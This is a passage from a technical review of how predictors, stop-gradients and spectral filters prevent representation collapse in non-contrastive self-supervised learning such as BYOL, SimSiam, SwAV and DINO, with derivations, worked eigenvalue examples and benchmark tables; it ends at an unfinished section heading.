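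In *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) used a still simpler model with no encoder. They optimised the feature vectors directly, matching each sample to a learnable vector for its class, and let a fraction $r$ of the samples belong to all classes at once. Without a predictor, these samples slowly pulled all the classes together. Adding a shared linear predictor did not prevent this, but adding a stop-gradient as well kept the classes apart in some directions. The eigenvalues of $W^2$ then clustered near 0, 1 and $1-r$, without weight decay.

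Only the directions with eigenvalue $1-r$ separated the classes. Along the directions with eigenvalue 1, every class had the same value, which a predictor can reproduce perfectly. If 5% of the samples are impossible, the useful eigenvalues of $W^2$ are 0.95 and the useless ones are 1, a difference that would be easy to miss in a histogram of predictor eigenvalues.

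## Third view: the predictor equalises the variance of the features

In the second view, weight decay determines which directions shrink to zero. Without it, the threshold is zero, so every direction with a positive eigenvalue grows to the same size. Halvagal, Laborieux and Zenke (2022), in *Implicit variance regularization in non-contrastive SSL*, treat this equalising as the main effect. On their account, the predictor and the stop-gradient push the variance of every feature direction toward a common value, although the loss has no variance term. The rank rises because weak directions catch up with strong ones. The common value and how fast the weak directions catch up depend on whether the loss scales the features to unit length.

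### The squared-error loss, one eigenvector at a time

The analysis uses a closed-form predictor, $W=C_z^{\alpha}$. With $\alpha=\tfrac12$ this is DirectPred without its small constant, and with $\alpha=1$ it is DirectCopy. The predictor has the same eigenvectors as $C_z$, and its eigenvalue along direction $m$ is $\lambda_m=s_m^{\alpha}$, where $s_m$ is the feature energy along that direction. Halvagal and colleagues also trained a linear predictor by gradient descent and found that its eigenvectors aligned with those of $C_z$ under both losses.

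Write $z_m$ and $z'_m$ for the components of the two views along eigenvector $m$. A rotation doesn't change lengths, so the squared error splits into one term per direction:

$$L=\tfrac12\sum_m\big(\lambda_m z_m-\mathrm{sg}(z'_m)\big)^2 ,$$

where $\mathrm{sg}$ marks the stop-gradient. The derivative with respect to $z_m$ is $\lambda_m(\lambda_m z_m-z'_m)$. Over many augmentations, the two views of an image have the same average. With a learning rate of one, that average follows

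$$\dot z_m=\lambda_m(1-\lambda_m)\,z_m .$$

The factor $1-\lambda_m$ is the gap between the target and the prediction. It is positive when $\lambda_m < 1$, so the features grow, and negative when $\lambda_m > 1$, so they shrink. The other factor, $\lambda_m$, appears because the gradient passes back through the predictor to reach the encoder. It slows learning along every direction that the predictor suppresses. The fixed points are $\lambda_m = 0$, which is unstable, and $\lambda_m = 1$.

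For the square-root predictor, these updates are ordinary gradient descent on the sum over directions of

$$V(s)=\tfrac14 s^2-\tfrac13 s^{3/2},$$

which is lowest at $s=1$. This makes the phrase "implicit variance regularisation" quite literal. VICReg, a method that has no predictor, instead adds a penalty for every feature whose standard deviation is below one. The existence of $V$ doesn't contradict the proof by Ponce and colleagues that stop-gradient training follows no smooth function in general, because their predictor is itself trained and their two views differ.

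### How long a weak direction takes

With the square-root predictor, $\lambda=\sqrt{s}$, and the equation for the features becomes

$$\dot\lambda=\lambda^2(1-\lambda).$$

This is the growth term of the second view with no augmentation variance and no weight decay. The time to get from $\lambda_0$ to $\lambda_1$ is the change in $\ln\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}-\frac1\lambda$. For small eigenvalues the $-\frac1\lambda$ term dominates, so a direction whose eigenvalue starts ten times smaller needs almost ten times as long.

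Halvagal and colleagues designed a loss, IsoLoss, that removes the leading factor $\lambda$:

$$L_{\mathrm{iso}}=\tfrac12\big\|z-\mathrm{sg}(z'+z-Wz)\big\|^2 .$$

The two copies of $z$ cancel, so the loss has the same value as before, but its gradient is $Wz-z'$, without the extra multiplication by $W$. The features then follow $\dot z_m=(1-\lambda_m)z_m$, and the eigenvalue follows $\dot\lambda=\lambda(1-\lambda)$.

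| Starting eigenvalue | Time to reach 0.9, ordinary loss | Time to reach 0.9, IsoLoss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13.3 | 4.4 |
| 0.01 | 105.7 | 6.8 |

Under the ordinary loss, the eigenvalue that starts at 0.01 reaches only 0.02 by time 50 and 0.28 by time 100, then covers most of the remaining distance in six more units of time. At time 50, a predictor with one mode of each kind has eigenvalues of 1.00 and 0.02. Its histogram looks like that of a rank-one projection, although the second eigenvalue is still growing. An eigenvalue near zero at a single checkpoint can therefore belong to either a dead direction or a slow one.

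Weight decay brings back the threshold of the second view. If it shrinks the features at a rate $\eta$, a mode is at equilibrium where $\lambda(1-\lambda)=\eta$. With IsoLoss the condition is $1-\lambda=\eta$, which has one solution and no threshold, so no direction collapses. Experiments with ResNet-18 encoders are consistent with this, although they used the cosine loss. With DirectPred, more weight decay left fewer large eigenvalues. With IsoLoss, all eigenvalues grew at every level of weight decay, but they ended up smaller when the decay was stronger.

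### The cosine loss has no fixed target

The scaling to length one in BYOL and SimSiam amounts to using the cosine of the angle between prediction and target. The length of the prediction contains every eigenvalue, so the directions no longer evolve separately. When the eigenvalues are of similar size, the rate of growth along direction $m$ is roughly proportional to

$$\lambda_m\sum_{k\ne m}\lambda_k(\lambda_k-\lambda_m).$$

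The largest eigenvalue has only negative terms in its sum and must shrink, while the smallest has only positive ones. Training stops when all the nonzero eigenvalues are equal, and the formula does not say at what value. For eigenvalues of 1, 0.8 and 0.6 the growth factors are:

| Eigenvalue | Squared error | Squared error, IsoLoss | Cosine | Cosine, IsoLoss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
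| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.56 |

Halvagal and colleagues also analysed the case of one dominant eigenvalue. The weak directions grow at a rate proportional to their share of the feature vector, and the dominant one shrinks at a rate proportional to the square of that share. The dominant direction therefore makes the weak ones grow well before it shrinks much itself.

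In a network with two outputs, squared error brought both eigenvalues to one from every starting point, whereas the cosine loss made them equal at a value that depended on where they started. For a linear encoder, this value can be calculated. The cosine loss does not depend on the length of the features, so its gradient is perpendicular to them, and very small steps leave the total energy unchanged. With the square-root predictor, eigenvalues of 1 and 0.2 correspond to energies of 1 and 0.04. The energies converge to their mean, 0.52, which gives a final eigenvalue of 0.72. If both eigenvalues start at half the size, they end at 0.36.

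Steps of ordinary size do change the length. A step of 0.1 at right angles to a vector of length one lengthens it to about 1.005, and such increases add up. The 2025 paper *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* calls this a catch-22, because it shows that the gradient of the cosine similarity shrinks as the features get longer. Weight decay works against the lengthening. The final size of the eigenvalues under the cosine loss therefore depends on initialisation, step size and weight decay, and only the ratios between eigenvalues are informative about the features.

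### Removing the stop-gradient or the predictor

The same equations give predictions for networks with a part missing.

| Configuration | Squared error | Cosine loss |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | all eigenvalues go to 1 | all become equal |
| No stop-gradient | all shrink to zero | all grow without limit |
| No predictor | nothing changes | all become equal, very slowly |

Small linear networks behaved as predicted in all six cases, and versions with a ReLU on the outputs looked similar. Three of the entries need careful interpretation.

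Without the stop-gradient, the squared-error features follow $\dot z_m=-(1-\lambda_m)^2z_m$. A mode with $\lambda_m=0.9$ shrinks at a rate of only 0.01, but one with $\lambda_m=0.1$ shrinks at 0.81, so collapse begins slowly and then speeds up. Yao and colleagues saw a similar delayed collapse in LeNet, a small image network, on handwritten digits. Accuracy rose early with or without the stop-gradient. The smallest distance between the representations of two classes then kept falling toward zero without the stop-gradient, but levelled off with it.

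The entry for the cosine loss without a stop-gradient is doubtful. Halvagal and colleagues derive that every eigenvalue diverges, but this loss also does not depend on the length of either vector, so very small steps can only move energy between directions, not raise the total. In a case with two directions, energy moves on average toward the stronger one, which is dimensional collapse. The growth in their simulation probably came from the finite size of the steps.

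The result that nothing changes without a predictor comes from averaging over augmentations. In the linear model of the second view, augmentation noise of variance $\sigma^2$ makes the encoder shrink at rate $\sigma^2$ when there is no predictor, which is the collapse that Tian and colleagues proved. Halvagal and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in their simulation, so the features shrink by only about 1% per unit of time.

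For the cosine loss without a predictor, they prove that the sum of the eigenvalues stays constant, and conclude that the features cannot collapse. A constant sum rules out features of length zero, but it does not rule out complete collapse to one nonzero vector, which happens in SimSiam without a predictor.

### Spectra and accuracy with a ResNet-18

Under squared error, the eigenvalues of the feature correlation matrix quickly settled in a narrow range around one with both DirectPred and IsoLoss, as the equations predict. With BYOL's usual nonlinear predictor, the eigenvalues spread over a large range of magnitudes, so a trained two-layer predictor doesn't equalise variance as the closed-form one does. However, the BYOL baseline had 40 times less weight decay than the closed-form runs, so it is hard to attribute the whole difference to the predictor.

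The results matched the predictions better under the cosine loss. DirectPred produced a few large eigenvalues early and then slowly brought the others to the same size. IsoLoss did this faster, and its accuracy rose faster early in training. BYOL with the nonlinear predictor also followed the predicted pattern under this loss, with eigenvalues joining the large ones in steps.

Halvagal and colleagues then compared accuracy on four datasets of small images, including TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. All runs used the cosine loss, and the results for the closed-form methods are averages over five seeds.

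| Method | Moving average | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL | yes | 92.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 | 38.3 |
| SimSiam | no | 90.7 | 66.3 | 87.5 | 39.8 |
| DirectPred | yes | 92.0 | 66.6 | 88.8 | 40.1 |
| DirectPred | no | 12.1 | 1.6 | 10.4 | 1.3 |
| DirectCopy | yes | 91.3 | 68.7 | 89.3 | 45.3 |
| IsoLoss | yes | 91.5 | 69.0 | 89.0 | 44.8 |
| IsoLoss | no | 91.5 | 64.3 | 87.4 | 40.4 |

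With a moving average, IsoLoss clearly beats DirectPred on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, but DirectCopy gets nearly the same scores as IsoLoss with the ordinary loss. Equal learning speeds therefore improve final accuracy only a little, and mostly affect how quickly learning starts.

Removing the moving average makes a much larger difference. DirectPred falls to about chance on every dataset, while IsoLoss keeps its 91.5% on CIFAR-10. Halvagal and colleagues take this as a sign that the moving average normally helps small eigenvalues grow, a job that IsoLoss does by other means. It can't be the whole explanation, since IsoLoss without a moving average loses 4.7 points on CIFAR-100 and 4.4 on TinyImageNet, and it also ends with fewer large eigenvalues. (They changed the optimiser and the learning rate along with the moving average, so some of the loss may come from there.)

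The theory does not explain the DirectPred result of 12.1%. According to the cosine equation, small eigenvalues are still learned without a moving average, only slowly. One possible reason for the mismatch is that the real algorithm computes its predictor from a running average over roughly 500 steps, whereas the theory uses the current features. If the features change quickly, the predictor no longer fits them.

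### Do the features become uncorrelated?

Equal energy in every direction means that the correlation matrix is a multiple of the identity, so individual features have equal energy and are uncorrelated. Liu, Suganuma and Okatani measured how far the feature correlation matrix was from the identity during 100 epochs of training on ImageNet, using validation images without augmentation, in *Bridging the Gap from Asymmetry Tricks to Decorrelation Principles* (2022). The distance fell for BYOL with a linear predictor, for BYOL and SimSiam with nonlinear predictors, and for VICReg and Barlow Twins, which penalise correlations directly.

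The distance depends on both unequal energies and correlations between features, so its fall does not prove that the energies became equal. The spectrum of BYOL's linear predictor after training on ImageNet is more direct evidence. Liu and colleagues found that the predictor became symmetric, that most of its 256 eigenvalues approached one positive constant $c$, and that the others went to zero. They describe the matrix as approaching $cI$, but since some eigenvalues are zero, it is more precisely $c$ times an orthogonal projection. The cosine equation leads to this pattern if some directions have not grown.

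They also tested whether an explicit constraint could replace the stop-gradient. Under the balancing law of the second view, $W^\top W$ and the feature correlation matrix become equal, so they added the squared difference between the two to the loss as a penalty. Because all-zero features satisfy this penalty, they also rescaled each feature to zero mean and unit variance. ImageNet accuracy after 100 epochs was 50.9% with the rescaling alone, 55.0% with rescaling and a stop-gradient, and 61.4% with rescaling and the penalty. A tuned version reached 67.3%, compared with 68.1% for SimSiam and 65.1% for VICReg with the same projector.

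Fixing the predictor at the identity makes the penalty push the features toward equal variance and zero correlation, much as in VICReg. This version reached 62.6% without rescaling, slightly better than the trained predictor in the same untuned setting. So pushing the correlation matrix directly toward the identity can prevent collapse by itself. This doesn't show that BYOL avoids collapse for the same reason, but the two kinds of method do seem to produce similar features.

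Newer JEPA training explicitly aims for equal variance. *VISReg* (2026) keeps VICReg's variance term to control the scale of the features, but replaces its covariance term, which it calls a weak proxy for isotropy (equal variance in all directions). The replacement compares the features with an isotropic Gaussian along many random directions, so it controls the shape of the distribution as well as the eigenvalues of its covariance.

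### Gaussian inputs, linear encoders and missing noise

The equations assume that gradient descent changes the features directly. In practice it changes the weights, and a weight update for one image also changes the features of others. Bao identifies this as the weakness of the analysis. Halvagal and colleagues address it with the neural tangent kernel, a matrix measuring how strongly an update for one input affects the output for another. With a linear encoder and independent Gaussian inputs of high dimension, any two inputs are nearly at right angles, so the cross-effects vanish and the equations hold.

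Their own simulated network had 15 input dimensions, so at most 15 inputs could be at right angles to one another. This doesn't matter for squared error, because the weights of a linear encoder obey exactly the same equation if the inputs have equal variance in every direction. That exact match doesn't hold for the cosine loss, but Bao's separate derivation from the weights, for very high dimensions, leads to much the same end state. His equation has the same coefficients for every direction, so the surviving eigenvalues share one stable value.

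For nonlinear networks, the kernel guarantees only that the real change in all the outputs, taken together, makes at most a right angle with the ideal change. With the square-root predictor and identical views, this means that the total of $V$ over all directions never rises. If every energy starts between zero and 16/9, the total starts below zero, so training cannot reach all-zero features, whose total is zero. It can still reach a state where one direction has all the energy, so the guarantee doesn't rule out dimensional collapse.

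The more serious omission is augmentation noise. With noise, a linear encoder trained with squared error stops growing when $\lambda$ reaches the agreement ratio, as in the second view, rather than one. In the simulations this ratio was 0.99 everywhere, so the eigenvalues looked equal.

The variances are thus equal only in the special case where augmentations disturb all directions equally, or hardly at all. A deep encoder can come close to this by learning features that cropping and colour changes barely affect. The ResNet-18 eigenvalues near one suggest that this encoder does so for many directions.

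## Fourth view: a rank gap between the two branches pulls the rank up

The first three views explain training through the predictor, but two image methods, SwAV and DINO, have no predictor and still avoid collapse. Zhuo and colleagues looked for what these methods share with BYOL and SimSiam. They trained all four on CIFAR-10 and computed the effective rank of each branch's output from the eigenvalues of its correlation matrix. In every method, the target branch had the higher effective rank throughout training, and the online branch's effective rank rose after a warm-up period. They found the same pattern on CIFAR-100.

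The proposed explanation, called the rank differential mechanism, is that the online branch has to match a target whose energy is spread over more dimensions than its own, so each matching step spreads the online branch's energy a little further.

### The predictor as a spectral filter

Suppose that the correlation matrices of the two outputs have the same eigenvectors. The branches then differ only in how much energy they have along each direction, and one number per direction describes the difference:

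$$g=\sqrt{\lambda_{\mathrm{on}}/\lambda_{\mathrm{tg}}} ,$$

where $\lambda_{\mathrm{on}}$ and $\lambda_{\mathrm{tg}}$ are the online and target energies. For a symmetric linear predictor without negative eigenvalues, and with the same weights in both branches, $g$ is the predictor's eigenvalue. For SwAV and DINO there is no such matrix, but the two spectra still give a value of $g$.

A low-pass filter here multiplies each direction by a factor $g$ that is larger for strong directions than for weak ones. Zhuo and colleagues found roughly this pattern in all four methods. They prove in Theorem 3 that if $g$ rises with the energy, the online output has a lower effective rank than the target. For example, if a strong direction has a target energy of 10 and a weak one has 1.1, and the predictor's eigenvalues are the agreement ratios from the first section, 0.90 and 0.09, then the online energies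 are 8.1 and 0.009. The effective rank is 1.38 for the target and 1.01 for the online output.

The theorem shows little more than that a steeper spectrum has a lower effective rank. It doesn't explain why a trained predictor should be low-pass. The eigenvalues of the best predictor are the agreement ratios, so it is low-pass only if the two views agree better along strong directions than along weak ones. Zhuo and colleagues argue that augmentations mostly add noise to weak directions, and the ratios they measured in BYOL and SimSiam support this, but this pattern depends on the images and augmentations. If random colour changes disturbed the strongest direction most, with ratios of 0.5 for an energy of 10 and 0.9 for an energy of 1, the online energies would be 2.5 and 0.81. The online output would then have the higher effective rank, 1.74 against 1.36. Wang and Zhang (2025) adopt the rank-gap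 account in *Diffusion As Self-Distillation*, but say that to their knowledge no strict theory explains why the predictor lowers the rank.

In the linear model of the second view, where augmentation noise is equal in every direction, all the ratios are the same, so the best predictor creates no gap. Weight decay on the predictor restores the gap because it lowers the eigenvalues of weak directions most.

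The assumption of shared eigenvectors was fairly accurate in the trained networks. The match between the two outputs was high in BYOL, SimSiam and SwAV, and in DINO, where it varied most, it stayed above 0.7 on a scale where one is a perfect match. However, the comparison included only the strongest directions, 512 of SimSiam's 2,048 and 128 of BYOL's 256. These directions hold over 99.99% of the energy, but the ones left out are those that have collapsed.

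### One step for a strong and a weak direction

Theorem 4 concerns the change in the online output during one gradient step. Zhuo and colleagues treat the output for each image as a vector that gradient descent can move freely. With the squared-error loss and a step size $\alpha$ between zero and one, the output $p$ moves part of the way toward the target $z_+$, to $(1-\alpha)p+\alpha z_+$. Write $r$ for the agreement ratio. The energy along a direction is then multiplied by

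$$(1-\alpha)^2+\frac{\alpha^2}{g^2}+2\alpha(1-\alpha)\frac{r}{g} .$$

The terms come from the old output, the target and the overlap between them. For a step of 0.1 and the best predictor ($g=r$), the two directions change as follows.

| | Strong direction | Weak direction |
|---|---|---|
| Target energy | 10 | 1.1 |
| Predictor eigenvalue | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Online energy before the step | 8.1 | 0.009 |
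| Growth factor | 1.002 | 2.20 |
| Online energy after the step | 8.12 | 0.020 |

The weak direction more than doubles while the strong one hardly changes, and the online effective rank rises from 1.009 to 1.017. The theorem predicts this for a predictor near its optimum.

The growth depends heavily on the step size. With the best predictor, the factor simplifies to $1+\alpha^2(1/g^2-1)$, which depends on $\alpha$ only through its square. Ten steps of 0.01 therefore multiply the weak energy by about 1.13, whereas one step of 0.1 multiplied it by 2.20, and in the limit of very small steps the growth disappears. The square appears because the best predictor's errors are uncorrelated with its outputs, so adding a fraction $\alpha$ of the error to the output adds only $\alpha^2$ times the error's energy. Along the weak direction, most of the error is augmentation noise from the second view. If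 each image's target were averaged over many second views, most of this noise would cancel. For a linear encoder and Gaussian inputs, the averaged target equals the current prediction, so the features would not change. Tian and colleagues ran into the same problem when the regression-optimal predictor left their encoder with no gradient from the loss.

The theorem also covers the case where the two views agree almost perfectly, so $r$ is close to one. The factor is then $(1-\alpha+\alpha/g)^2$. For eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.3, a step of 0.1 multiplies the two energies by 1.02 and 1.52, and this growth persists when the steps are small. But if the views agree perfectly, the best predictor is the identity, which leaves no gap. The predictor therefore has to stay away from its optimum to keep the gap, which a closed-form predictor can do.

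For small steps, the factor is about $1+2\alpha(r/g-1)$, where $r$ is the agreement ratio and $g$ is the predictor's eigenvalue. A direction grows if $g$ is below $r$, which is the growth condition of the second view without weight decay. The weak direction gains on the strong one only if its $r/g$ is larger, so from the strong direction to the weak one, the predictor's eigenvalue must fall by a larger factor than the agreement ratio. DirectPred's square-root rule does not meet this condition in the example. Its rescaled eigenvalues are 1 and 0.33, so the filter is low-pass, and the online effective rank is far below the target's. But one step of 0.1 multiplies the strong energy by 0.98 and the weak energy by 0.95, so the online effective rank falls slightly. The two conditions in Theorem 4 exclude this case, and a low-pass filter does not guarantee growth without them.

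Wang and Zhang describe a loop in which a higher rank in the online output spreads back through the predictor to the encoder's features, and from there through the moving average to the target. Theorem 4 proves only the first step of this loop. Like the equations of the third view, it does not establish whether gradient descent on the weights of a real network produces the remaining steps.

### Why the target must not follow

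The rank gap can also close because the target's rank falls. If gradients reach the target too, it moves toward the online output by the same rule. In the example, a step of 0.1 then lowers the target's weak energy from 1.1 to 0.89 and its strong energy from 10 to 9.64, and its effective rank falls from 1.38 to 1.34. The stop-gradient prevents this, so only the online output can move to reduce the loss.

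### The same gap without a predictor

A method can also create the gap by changing the target. Multiplying a direction by $g$ with the online filter is equivalent to multiplying that direction of the target by $1/g$. This is a high-pass filter on the target branch, which strengthens weak directions relative to strong ones.

SwAV scores each feature vector against a set of learned prototype vectors, then uses the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm to turn the scores into target codes. The algorithm alternately rescales the columns and rows of the score table so that every prototype gets an equal share of the batch. Suppose two images have scores of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3) on two prototypes, so both score higher on the first. Dividing each column by its sum and then each row by its sum gives (0.69, 0.31) and (0.37, 0.63). The second image now has a higher value on the second prototype, and the effective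 rank of the codes has risen from 1.11 to 1.37. SwAV, as introduced in *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments* (2020), uses three rounds of rescaling. Zhuo and colleagues found that one round already produces a high-pass filter.

*Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO, which applies two simpler operations to the target. Centring subtracts a running average of the target outputs, which prevents one output from dominating but pushes all outputs toward being equal. Sharpening has the opposite effect. It lowers the temperature of the softmax that turns the target's scores into probabilities, which makes differences between scores count more. For two scores that differ by 0.1, the online branch's temperature of 0.1 gives odds of 2.7 to 1, while the target's initial temperature of 0.04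 gives 12 to 1. Images with different top scores then have targets that barely overlap. In Zhuo and colleagues' measurements, centring produced a high-pass filter only when the target's temperature was also below the online one.

The rank gap measured in SwAV and DINO may partly reflect growth in the differences between codes relative to their average. Softmax outputs are all positive, so their average is never zero, and Zhuo and colleagues keep this average in the correlation matrix. In the two-image example, the differences between the codes lie along a single direction before and after the rescaling, and the effective rank rises only because these differences grow relative to the average.

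### A symmetric network that spreads out along few dimensions

To find out what the asymmetry contributes, Zhuo and colleagues built SymSimSiam, which has no predictor, treats both branches alike and subtracts the average feature vector $\mu$ before comparing two views. For features of length one, its loss equals the ordinary alignment loss minus the variance of the features, plus a constant. Training therefore spreads the features of different images apart as well as matching views of the same image.

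This was enough to prevent complete collapse. The variance rose during training, and a linear probe reached good accuracy, though clearly below SimSiam's. However, the energy was concentrated in far fewer dimensions than in SimSiam. Variance can be high even in few dimensions. For example, points spread evenly around a great circle of a sphere have the maximum variance but occupy only two dimensions. The two branches of SymSimSiam had nearly the same eigenvalues, and its loss fell steadily, while SimSiam's loss stayed higher and did not fall consistently.

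Weng, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *An Investigation into Whitening Loss for Self-supervised Learning*, got a similar result with batch normalisation, which gives every feature the same variance across a batch. Batch normalisation prevented collapse to a point, but the rank of the features stayed low. Hua and colleagues' experiments with a fixed variance are consistent with this.

A small average feature vector can't be what makes the rank grow, because SymSimSiam removes the average explicitly and still uses few dimensions. *The Common Stability Mechanism behind most Self-Supervised Learning Approaches* (Jha, Blaschko and colleagues, 2024) argues instead that BYOL, SimSiam, SwAV and DINO avoid collapse because each of them keeps this average small. That is a plausible account of complete collapse, since a large average makes all images look alike.

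### Filters designed by hand

If any low-pass filter on the online branch or high-pass filter on the target branch works, a hand-chosen filter can replace the learned predictor. Zhuo and colleagues computed the singular values $\sigma$ of each batch of projector outputs and multiplied each direction by a function of $\sigma$. The table gives SimSiam's accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18.

| Filter | 100 epochs | 200 epochs | 400 epochs |
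|---|---|---|---|
| Trained linear predictor | 72.42 | 83.67 | 88.90 |
| Trained nonlinear predictor | 74.00 | 84.39 | 89.41 |
| Online, $\sigma$ (DirectPred) | 73.91 | 82.74 | 86.51 |
| Online, $\log(1+\sigma)$ | 75.70 | 80.47 | 86.76 |
| Target, $\sigma^{-0.3}$ | 77.33 | 85.57 | 88.74 |
| Target, $\sigma^{-0.5}$ | 78.17 | 85.52 | 88.43 |
| Target, $\sigma^{-1}$ | 77.33 | 86.44 | 88.50 |

The target filters were well ahead at 100 epochs but had lost their lead by 400. On ImageNet, the target filter $\sigma^{-0.3}$ reached 67.73%, about the same as SimSiam's trained predictor (67.97%), while the online filter $\log(1+\sigma)$ reached 64.67%. A larger gap at the start seems to speed up learning without improving the final result. In BYOL, some of the advantage lasted. On CIFAR-100 after 400 epochs, $\sigma^{-0.3}$ reached 65.88%, compared with 60.66% for a trained linear predictor and 67.41%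 for the default nonlinear one.

Another online filter, $\log\sigma$, also worked, reaching 87.52% on CIFAR-10 at 400 epochs. It increases with $\sigma$, as the hypothesis requires, but when $\sigma$ is below one it is negative and its magnitude grows as $\sigma$ shrinks. If any singular values were below one, the filter flipped the sign of those directions and amplified the weakest of them, which a low-pass filter would not do.

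The target filter $\sigma^{-1}$ gives every direction the same energy, an operation called whitening. Weng, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Modulate Your Spectrum in Self-Supervised Learning*, applied the same power of $\sigma$ to both branches and found that it prevented collapse only near full whitening, for exponents between about −0.9 and −1.1. Zhuo and colleagues' one-sided filters worked from −0.3 to −1. This is good evidence that a difference between the branches helps, since a mild filter is enough on one side and fails on both. (The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because in the two-sided version gradients also pass through the filter.)

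### Reversing the gap, and working without one

Wang and Zhang tested the gap in image generation. In a latent diffusion model, an encoder compresses images into feature vectors, called latents, and a predictor learns to recover them from noisy copies. Developers usually train the encoder first and then freeze it. When Wang and Zhang trained the encoder and predictor together, the effective rank of the latents dropped to nearly one. A stop-gradient on the target slowed the drop but did not prevent it. In that run, the predictor's output included the added noise, which has energy in every direction, so the output had a higher effective rank than the target. Wang and Zhang then made the predictor predict the clean latent instead, which lowered the rank of its output, and the effective rank of the latents rose smoothly.

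The condition helped repair a method it was not designed for, which is encouraging. But Wang and Zhang also prove that the old and new losses are equivalent, so the sign of the gap depends partly on which quantity one calls the predictor's output. The change also altered what the network had to compute, so the experiment does not isolate the gap's effect.

Whitening both branches removes the rank gap between the two outputs, because both spectra are then flat. Weng, Huang and colleagues found that features still kept a high rank under two common ways of whitening. They rewrote the loss as an online network matching a whitened target and proved that its minimum requires features of full rank. Whitening with PCA also gives a flat target spectrum, but it led to dimensional collapse because the targets for the same images changed too much from epoch to epoch. So features can keep a high rank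 without a rank gap between the outputs, but a high-rank target isn't enough to ensure this if it is unstable. DINO also failed to converge when the target copied the online weights, even with centring and sharpening.

Zhuo and colleagues limit their low-pass hypothesis to designs that work well in practice, and add that a high-pass filter on the online output would probably fail. The hypothesis is hard to refute because it doesn't cover designs that fail. The strongest test would be a method that succeeds with a flat or reversed filter. Richemond and colleagues started a predictor at the identity, so that it passed every direction equally, and it made no progress, as the rank-gap account predicts. De Melo Costa and colleagues got the opposite result in JEPAs. When they biased a transformer predictor toward the identity at the start of training, both effective rank and accuracy improved on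 tabular data and images. Their bias acts on the attention weights, which determine how the predictor mixes parts of the input, so it doesn't directly set which feature directions pass through. Whether the result supports the hypothesis depends on whether that predictor became low-pass later in training.

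## Whether the eigenvalues end at exactly zero or one

Richemond and colleagues reported that the eigenvalues of BYOL's linear predictor converge to zero or one after rescaling, which divides them all by the largest. The projection account gives eigenvalues of exactly zero or one. The equal-variance account also gives ones under squared error without augmentation noise, but in the other two accounts the surviving eigenvalues generally stay below one. Rescaling can hide these differences, to an extent that depends on how unevenly the augmentations disturb the features.

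### Four predicted end states

In the projection account, each eigenvalue is close to zero or one during training, and all end at one. In the linear model of Tian and colleagues, each eigenvalue ends at zero or at a positive value below one that depends on augmentation noise and weight decay. In the equations of Halvagal and colleagues, the eigenvalues all approach one under squared error and some common value under the cosine loss. The eigenvalues in the filter account of Zhuo and colleagues are the agreement ratios, which can be anywhere between zero and one.

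Suppose every direction has a shared variance of 1 and an augmentation variance of 0.25, so the agreement ratio is 0.8 everywhere. The surviving eigenvalues in Tian and colleagues' model end at 0.746 with a weight decay of 0.05, while the noise-free equations for squared error give 1. Dividing by the largest eigenvalue turns every surviving eigenvalue into 1, and each collapsed direction adds a zero. A histogram of rescaled eigenvalues would therefore look the same under all four accounts.

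Now let the augmentation variances be 0.05, 0.5 and 5, with the shared variance still 1.

| Account | Final eigenvalues | Divided by the largest |
|---|---|---|
| Projection of rank two | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Linear model, weight decay 0.05 | 0.90, 0.61, 0 | 1, 0.68, 0 |
| Equal variance, squared error | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Equal variance, cosine loss | all the same | 1, 1, 1 |
| Agreement ratios | 0.95, 0.67, 0.17 | 1, 0.70, 0.18 |

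The rank of two in the top row is a choice, because the projection account does not determine the rank during training. The row with weight decay assumes that the first two directions start above their thresholds. The third direction's only stable value is zero.

The equal-variance rows leave out augmentation noise. With noise, a linear encoder trained with squared error stops growing when each eigenvalue reaches its agreement ratio. The cosine loss gives a similar result if the features have about the same length for every image. The growth of a direction with agreement ratio $r$ and eigenvalue $\lambda$ is then proportional to $\lambda(r-c\lambda)$, where $c$ is the same for all directions. Training therefore stops when the eigenvalues are proportional to the agreement ratios, which makes them equal only if the ratios are equal. With noise included, the equal-variance and filter accounts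 therefore predict the same rescaled spectrum of 1, 0.70 and 0.18.

Agreement ratios alone would rarely split the eigenvalues cleanly into zeros and ones. Suppose a rescaled eigenvalue counts as one above 0.95 and as zero below 0.05, and the best direction has an augmentation variance of 0.05. A clean split then requires every other direction to have an augmentation variance below about 0.105 or above 20. Variances between these limits, which differ by a factor of almost 200, give intermediate eigenvalues.

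Weight decay helps to empty the lower part of this range. In the linear model with a decay of 0.05 and a shared variance of 1, no nonzero eigenvalue can end below 0.1. With a decay of 0.2, the nonzero eigenvalues end between 0.40 and 0.72, or between 0.55 and 1 after rescaling. They are then well separated from zero but still not all at one. However, the larger decay makes the eigenvalue of every direction with an augmentation variance above 0.25 fall to zero.

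### How an eigenvalue rises toward one

The agreement ratio rises when the encoder makes a direction less sensitive to augmentation. A direction with a shared variance of 1 and an augmentation variance of 1 has a ratio of 0.5. Reducing the augmentation variance to 0.1 raises the ratio to 0.91, and reducing it to 0.01 raises the ratio to 0.99.

A linear encoder cannot raise the agreement ratio of a feature that depends on a single input, because scaling the input changes its shared and augmentation variances by the same factor. It can raise the ratio of a feature that combines inputs by changing their weights. Suppose a feature adds two independent inputs, each with a shared variance of 1, and their augmentation variances are 0.05 and 5. With equal weights, the agreement ratio is 2/7.05, or 0.28. Reducing the weight on the noisier input to a tenth raises the ratio to 0.91. A deep encoder can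 also compute new features that cropping and colour changes barely affect.

An eigenvalue reaches exactly one only if augmentation has no effect on its direction and there is no weight decay. With a weight decay of 0.05, even a noise-free direction in the linear model ends at 0.947.

An eigenvalue near one can also come from the average feature vector. Both views contain the same average, so if the network does not subtract it, its direction has a high agreement ratio. If the average contributes an energy of 4 and augmentation a variance of 0.1, the ratio is 0.98, even if the direction does not distinguish between images.

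### How an eigenvalue falls to zero

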